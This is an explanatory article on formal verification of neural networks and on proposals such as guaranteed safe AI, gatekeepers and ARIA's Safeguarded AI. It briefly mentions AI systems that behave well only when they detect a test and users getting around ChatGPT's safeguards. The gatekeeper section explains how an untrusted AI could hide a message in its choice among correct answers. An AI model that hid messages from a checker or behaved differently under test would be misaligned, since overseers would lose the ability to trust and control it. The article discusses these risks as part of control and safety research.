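Small networks can be harder to verify than large ones. PyRAT proved 15 of the 18 specifications about VGG-16 but none of the 68 true ones about the drone controller, which has 275 parameters. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because PyRAT had 20 minutes for each VGG-16 specification and less than half a minute for each drone controller specification. With more even time limits, NNV proved 93 specifications about CIFAR-100 networks with millions of parameters but none of the 50 true ones in SAT ReLU, whose networks have at most 35,000 parameters.

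In those small benchmarks, the specification covers a wide region, sometimes every input the network could receive. If the network has only a few inputs, as in ACAS Xu, a verifier can split that region into smaller ones. This is impractical with 3,072 inputs, and nobody entered a benchmark with a property that must hold for an image classifier over all possible images.

The extended track added properties that compare two runs or two networks, which VNN-LIB 2.0 had made possible. One benchmark, judging by its name, compares pairs of ACAS Xu networks. α,β-CROWN proved 46 of its specifications and refuted the other 4, but only four tools solved any of them. Another benchmark tests whether ACAS Xu outputs always move in one direction as an input grows, and all 50 of its specifications were false.

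### A logic formula inside a network

Katz and colleagues proved in the Reluplex paper that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. Someone who is told which neurons are active can quickly check for a counterexample, because only a linear problem remains. But a method that always found the answer quickly without being told could also be used to quickly solve every other problem whose solutions are quick to check, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

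The proof turns a logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or not b or c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies all the clauses at once. The SAT ReLU benchmark contains 100 networks of this kind, because its designer, Edoardo Manino, wanted tasks with known answers. The translation can go as follows:

1. Each variable becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true).
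2. Each clause becomes a hidden neuron that outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. For "a or not b or c", this neuron is ReLU(b − a − c).
3. The first output, y1, is 1 minus the sum of these neurons. It reaches 1 only when every clause neuron is 0.
4. Setting every input to 0.5 would also make all the clause neurons 0, whatever the formula is. To exclude such values, the second output, y2, adds up ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) over all inputs x. Each term is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between.

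The verifier then looks for an input with y1 ≥ 1 and y2 ≤ 0, which exists exactly when the formula has a solution. For a formula with v variables and c clauses, the network has a single hidden layer of c + 2v neurons, so even shallow networks can be hard to verify.

This result still stands because the translation doesn't rely on any unproved assumption. Whether NP-complete problems have fast algorithms (the P versus NP question) remains open. But lower bounds on running time that assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT needs exponential time, are no longer supported. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof (Lance Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, October 2026).

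NP-completeness describes the worst case. Tjeng and colleagues settled the queries with 121 unstable neurons in a few seconds, even though each had up to 2^121 cases, or about 10^36. The bounds ruled out whole branches early, so most cases never had to be checked.

### Unstable neurons, depth and memory

The number of unstable neurons depends on how a network is built as well as on what it computes. A tool called Relusplitter uses this to make benchmarks harder. Suppose a neuron's input z always lies between 1 and 3, so that the neuron is always active and passes on z. One can replace it with

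2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z),

which also equals z. The function is the same, but both new neurons are unstable. Ten such replacements turn one case into 1,024. On a benchmark that mixes original and altered networks, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved all 96 true specifications, PyRAT 70 and Bright 58.

Depth is a separate problem because each layer's bounds are computed from the already loose bounds of the layer before. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives a small example with x1 and x2 between −1 and 1. One layer computes y1 = x1 + x2 and y2 = x1 − x2, and the next computes y1 + y2, which equals 2·x1 and so lies between −2 and 2. Interval bounds give −4 to 4, twice the true width. After 20 layers with the same weights, they would be 1,024 times too wide.

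Linear bounds avoid this error by tracing each value back to the inputs, though every unstable ReLU adds some error of its own. Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured the effect of using intervals instead for some of the hidden layers. On digit classifiers with 256 neurons per layer, the lower bounds barely changed for two-layer networks, but worsened by up to 5.6 for four-layer networks and by up to 792 for six-layer networks, which makes the six-layer bounds useless.

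They had made that compromise to save memory, which also limits the size of network that can be verified. In their test, a single hidden layer of 262,144 neurons with 4,096 inputs needed 26.8 gigabytes of memory to verify 2,048 inputs at once, more than the competition's graphics processor has. Splitting the work between two processors halved this. Another method stores the weights in pieces and reassembles one layer at a time. It gives exactly the same bounds as a single processor and cut peak memory by 34% to 39% on wide networks. During branch and bound, however, most of the memory goes to the adjustable slopes that α,β-CROWN keeps for each neuron, so dividing the weights helps less.

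### Why attention is harder to bound

The vision transformers in the competition have only two or three layers, with three attention heads each, and use a kind of normalisation that is easier to verify than the usual one. Their accuracy on CIFAR-10 is about 60%. α,β-CROWN still left 77 of 200 tasks unsolved with a limit of 100 seconds per task, even though the transformers have only about 1/2,000 as many parameters as VGG-16.

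A transformer divides its input into tokens, which are pieces of an image or text. An attention head computes a query and a key for each token and multiplies one token's query by another's key to get a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the head uses these weights to average information from all the tokens.

Attention multiplies together two quantities that both depend on the input, whereas a ReLU network multiplies the input only by fixed weights. If a query and a key both equal x, and x lies between −1 and 1, their product is x² and can't be negative. Interval arithmetic still gives a lower bound of −1 because it treats the two as independent. Splitting also works less well for attention. A ReLU consists of two straight pieces, so a single split makes it exact, but a product or a softmax is curved, so each split only reduces the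 error.

Softmax adds a further dependence between the weights, because they must sum to 1. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which three weights lie in [0.5, 0.7], [0.3, 0.5] and [0.2, 0.4]. Taken separately, these ranges allow the first two weights to both be 0.5, so a verifier that ignores the sum can't prove that the head attends most to the first token. With the sum included, the first weight must exceed the second by at least 0.2, because the first is at least 0.5 and the third is at least 0.2, which leaves at most 0.3 for the second.

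### Training networks that are easier to verify

Developers can also change the network to suit the verifier. Certified training, which several networks in earlier sections had undergone, often minimises a mixture such as

loss = (1 − w)·(loss on the worst input an attack finds) + w·(loss on the worst output that interval bounds allow).

The second term rewards weights that keep the bounds tight. A larger w makes proofs easier and usually lowers accuracy.

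Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers with a loss of this kind and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. "Proved" is the share of images that the network classified correctly and α,β-CROWN proved robust.

| Images and ε | Network | Accuracy | Proved | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
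| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard width | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

Mao and colleagues reached 91.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with standard training. Certified training lowers accuracy by about 8 percentage points at ε = 2/255 and 34 at ε = 8/255, even though the larger ε is a change of only 3% of the brightness scale.

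The first two rows also show how slow verification makes progress in training hard to see. The wide network appears less robust, with 60.3% of images proved robust compared with 66.0% for the other network. But if all the images that timed out were robust, the wide network would reach 74.6% and the other 72.6%, so nobody can tell from these figures which is more robust. For the 2026 competition, Kaulen picked 60 tasks from this experiment, including 36 that had taken more than 100 seconds or timed out, and α,β-CROWN left 22 unsolved.

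### Language models

No entry in the table is a language model. Besides the difficulty of handling attention, the input region is hard to define for text. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are about 10^90 texts of 20 tokens, and no simple rule identifies which ones mean the same thing. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that researchers still lack an adequate mathematical model of tokens and changes of meaning, and that verifiers so far handle only small networks. But it expects proofs of individual properties to become feasible for models with billions of parameters.

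The safeNLP benchmark limits verification to a small classifier with 128 hidden neurons, leaving out the language model that produces its inputs. The benchmark's designers wrote variations of a sentence, such as a question about whether the user is talking to a robot, and used an existing language model to convert each variation into a list of numbers. They then drew the smallest box containing these lists. A proof shows that the classifier assigns the right class to every point in the box, but a new paraphrase may fall outside it. Even with this simplification, 662 of the 1,080 specifications were false.

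In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang and colleagues analyse GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters. They let every number in each token's representation change by up to ε. They estimate that an ε of 0.001 to 0.002 covers only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so no text except the original prompt falls within this range.

The strongest results are for single attention heads in GPT-2's first layer. Earlier research had found two heads that attend to repeated words. The method proved that one head kept its strongest attention on the same token in all 60 test sentences, each containing a name twice, with ε = 0.0005. It could prove this for the other head in only one sentence. These proofs cover one internal step and don't guarantee anything about what GPT-2 writes.

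Zhang and colleagues also report certificates that the next token stays the same, which depend on an error term they estimated from samples and then doubled for safety. On a small test network, the sampled estimate was at most 1.33% of the error bound they could prove, so a full proof might have to allow for an error at least 75 times larger. They describe all their certificates as sound and found no counterexample in 450 tests, but a maximum estimated from samples can be too low. By the definition of soundness in the first section, the next-token certificates are therefore strong evidence but not yet proofs. The method also slows down quickly as networks grow. On GPT-2 medium, with 355 million parameters, it took about 45 minutes per example and certified 41.1% of examples, while attacks and random tests found no counterexample for up to 90.9%.

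Two other approaches examine the text a model could produce rather than regions of inputs. *Veriphi* (2026) describes one of them, BEAVER, as a systematic search through possible outputs. BEAVER handles rules that, once broken, stay broken however the text continues, such as a ban on a certain word, so the search can drop a text at the first violation.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) calculates a lower bound on the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. A bound of 2% would mean that this probability is at least 2%, but a bound of zero would not show that the model is safe. Neither bound would apply to the same question in different words.

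## Proposals to verify advanced AI systems against a formal specification

Verifiers can prove very little about what a language model will write, yet some researchers want mathematical guarantees for AI systems that could cause a catastrophe. Their most ambitious proposal is guaranteed safe AI. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, define it as a family of approaches with three components:

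- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification in that world model.

The theorem about the car in a crosswind has the same structure. The equations for the car and the wind are the world model, the specification is that the car never leaves the road, and Marabou and a theorem prover together are the verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this approach to household robots, medical diagnosis, DNA synthesis and an AI that designs climate interventions.

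Proponents of formal verification argue that testing can't give enough confidence in advanced AI systems. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. A more capable system might also recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then.

### Levels of assurance

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of building each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The ranks can't be compared across components.

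| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the training data contains hidden assumptions | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A learned black-box simulator | The intuitions of human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against human-made ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standardised tests |
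| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Randomised tests built from templates |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | Logical formulas in which neural networks recognise some of the concepts | Automated search for failures, using only outputs |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | AI-written parts, all audited by people | The same search, also using internal states |
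| 6 | – | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | – | – | Level 7, with a known amount still uncovered at any time |
| 9 | – | – | A proven upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | – | – | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

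A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. The sound verifiers in earlier sections reach level 9 for the queries they can finish, because a proof means the probability of failure is zero. However, the ten ACAS Xu properties do not include a world model.

A world model may itself be wrong, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to account for this. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for n steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least

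(1 − ε)^n.

For a system that acts once a second, an ε of 0.001 guarantees only a 37% chance of staying safe for 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. With an ε of 0.00001, the guaranteed chance is 99%. Someone still has to justify the value of ε by other means, because a proof inside the model cannot do so.

### Checking the output instead of the network

Steve Omohundro, one of the paper's authors, accepts that bounding the behaviour of a transformer probably isn't practical. In a comment on Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, he proposes a gatekeeper instead. The AI may compute its answer in any way, but must supply a proof that the answer meets the specification. A small program checks the proof and blocks the answer if the check fails.

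Nora Ammann describes a design with two controllers for a system that acts continuously. One is an advanced controller, which can be an unverified AI. The other is a simple backup, and the system must always stay in a state from which the backup can make it safe.

Suppose a car is driving towards a wall at 20 metres per second, and its backup controller can slow it by 5 metres per second each second. It then needs 20²/(2·5) = 40 metres to stop. Every tenth of a second, a small program predicts the car's position two steps ahead. At 45 metres from the wall, the car would be at 41 metres after two steps and could still stop, so the AI keeps control. At 43 metres, two steps would take it to 39, which is too close to stop, so the program switches to the backup at the next step. The car brakes from 41 metres and stops one metre short of the wall.

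This argument requires verifying only the backup and the switching rule, not the AI's weights. But it fails if the road is wet and the brakes slow the car by only 4 metres per second each second, because the car then needs 50 metres to stop and hits the wall.

A gatekeeper also has to consider that an untrusted AI could hide a message in a correct answer. If 1,024 answers meet the specification, the AI's choice among them can carry a ten-bit message. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI can then only give the answer or withhold it, which conveys at most one bit. Many useful tasks have more than one acceptable answer, and for those she suggests limiting the size of the possible message.

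### The dispute over world models and harm

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, turned down an offer to co-author the 2024 paper. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he objects that a world model only replaces one problem with another, because someone then has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend that effort working out directly what could go wrong.

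Much of the argument concerns machines that synthesise DNA. Tegmark and Omohundro's *Provably safe systems* (2023) claims that provably safe infrastructure could stop a bioterrorist attack. Andrew Dickson replied that one should not expect provably safe DNA synthesis machines. According to Ammann, who answers his critique, he argues that predicting whether a virus is dangerous would require simulating an entire human body at the molecular level.

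Ammann replies that a model can leave out most of the detail if it errs on the safe side. To prove that a virus can't infect people, one could check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair lets the virus into a cell, it can't infect anyone. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, and it covers only infection, while the example in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* includes sequences that could help produce toxic chemicals. Ammann concedes that her wider plan for biological defence is beyond current capabilities.

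In Omohundro's simpler proposal, a biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine can't make anything else. This is much more plausible because it needs a model of the machine, not of the human body. It is also a smaller claim than the one in the 2024 paper, where an AI verifies that the risk from any given sequence is below a set limit.

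The word "harm" poses a similar problem. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that it is vague, and that whether a chatbot's advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world. An easily measured substitute may work in normal situations but fail once a capable AI optimises for it. Ammann recommends the verification approach for well-understood systems such as electrical grids and supply chains, where a specification can state which conditions to avoid without defining harm in general. She doesn't consider it promising for chatbots.

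That concession answers the objection for grids but excludes the systems most people use. In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates discuss only closed domains when they argue for feasibility, but cite the dangers of near-future AI when they argue for importance. Even in a closed domain, the formal definition may be wrong. In the discussion of *Provably Safe AI Worldview and Projects*, a former cryptographer writes that cryptographers often prove a design secure and later find a mistake in the proof or in the definition of security.

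Some of the disagreement is about how much the proponents promise. Dickson wrote that they expect to guarantee failure rates of 0% in the physical world. Martinez Suñe, who now works on the British programme described below, replied that the proposal in the 2024 paper is to quantify the risk, not to guarantee that it is zero. He is right about that paper, but *Provably safe systems* contains much stronger claims.

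Hatfield-Dodds also argues that monitoring a system while it runs would be pointless if its safety were guaranteed. This objection seems weak, because a proof holds only while its world model is accurate, and a monitor can detect when it is not, for example when a road that the model assumes is dry is wet.

### Safeguarded AI in 2026

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder. David Dalrymple, first author of the 2024 paper, launched it, and Ammann now directs it. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

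ARIA has since stopped a competition to fund machine-learning research for the programme. It explained in November 2025 that Dalrymple had come to expect ordinary AI progress to supply many of the capabilities soon anyway, and thought it more likely than not that no applicant would win (ARIA, 2025). Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, that the £18 million set aside for the competition went to software tools instead. She also writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

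The tools are meant to let large numbers of AI agents write models, specifications and proofs together. They include a common language for systems that combine software, physics, chance and neural networks, and a database that accepts a theorem only with a valid proof. They also help people examine specifications, because a specification can be wrong even if every proof is correct.

ARIA also cancelled a planned round of funding for applications to physical systems. It writes on its *Safeguarded AI* page that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. The agency now funds eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, on subjects from containing AI agents to protecting the code on Android devices. Earlier projects on physical systems continue to their planned end, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains whose team interviewed more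 than 80 professionals. The programme ends in late 2027.

This change postpones the test of whether the original idea works, though it doesn't show that the idea was wrong. Critics mostly doubt that anyone can model the physical world well enough, and that problem is smallest in software.

Hatfield-Dodds offered to bet up to $10,000, at odds of up to 10 to 1, that by the end of 2026 nobody would produce a mechanical lock with a valid proof that it can't be picked. A co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* accepted, but later put the chance of such a lock below 10% because no relevant project had started.

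### Compact proofs about small transformers

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what algorithm a network's weights carry out. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used an explanation of this kind to prove facts about a network, whereas gatekeepers leave the network unexplained.

They trained 151 small transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Average accuracy was 99.92%. The specification was a lower bound on accuracy over all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, not just inputs near a few examples.

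The transformers all work in much the same way. The attention head gives the number n+1 about 3.4 times the weight of n, then copies what it attends to. For the input 50, 49, 49, 49, it puts about 3.4/(3.4 + 3), or 53%, of its attention on the 50. If the other numbers are much smaller, nearly all of the attention goes to the largest.

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies that use this explanation to different degrees. These are three of them:

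| Proof | How it works | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Runs the network on every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | Checks inputs with at most three different numbers and bounds the rest | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Uses more of the explanation to avoid checking even those | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The cubic proof takes about four million times less computation than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. Its advantage grows with the length of the input, because each additional number makes brute force take at least 64 times as long. Cutting computation by a further factor of 16 lowers the guaranteed accuracy by another 25 points. Some of the shortest proofs at first guaranteed an accuracy of only 0.0003%, but comparable proofs that used more of the explanation guaranteed over 60%.

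The main obstacle is the part of the network that nobody can explain. It looks like small random errors, which mostly do little harm in practice. But a proof has to cover the case where they combine in the worst possible way, and over several components this can make the bound useless. Larger networks have many more components, so the result for one layer is little evidence of whether the method would work for them.

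*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) lists two later uses of the method, by Wu et al. and Jaburi et al., and recommends it for judging explanations. A good explanation should give a proof that is short and tight. Such a proof covers every possible input, unlike the GPT-2 certificates in the previous section.

### Proofs written by AI

Gross and Agrawal also worked on a project that made proofs about ordinary software much cheaper to produce. Anthropic and the company Theorem report in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

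RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* describes the procedure:

1. Claude took existing fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to try to make it crash, and turned them into formal specifications.
2. It wrote proofs that 239 entry points in the libraries meet these specifications. The proofs concern the compiled machine code.
3. The theorem prover Rocq checked the proofs.
4. When Claude found a bug, it repaired the code and wrote a new proof.

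One of the bugs, in an image decoder, appears only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than 2 gigabytes of memory. The guarantees hold only for the stated properties, inputs and assumptions, and only for single-threaded programs on RISC-V processors in a model of Linux.

TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude* reports that Claude has also written a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which took 11 days and 13 million lines. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that an AI that writes proofs doesn't have to be trustworthy, because the checker rejects any invalid proof. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues still described proofs about software as a very heavy burden that AI might one day lift, but much of that burden is now gone for gatekeepers that check programs.

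Learned weights are harder to specify and verify than ordinary code. "This program never crashes" is easy to state and applies to almost any software, but there is no similar formula for "this model never gives harmful advice". Code also has parts with known purposes, which a proof can follow one by one, but a trained network has no such plan. The experiment by Gross and colleagues shows how much a proof loses when part of the network remains unexplained. Better AI might find the missing explanations, but the 123 libraries are no evidence of that, since none of the proofs concerns what a network has learned.

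In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark suggests verifying ordinary code instead of a network's weights. He conjectures that more intelligent networks will be able to express a larger share of their knowledge as code, which an AI could then verify. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software wherever it performs as well as machine learning, but he expects machine learning to stay ahead on the tasks it does best. People would keep using unverified networks for those tasks.
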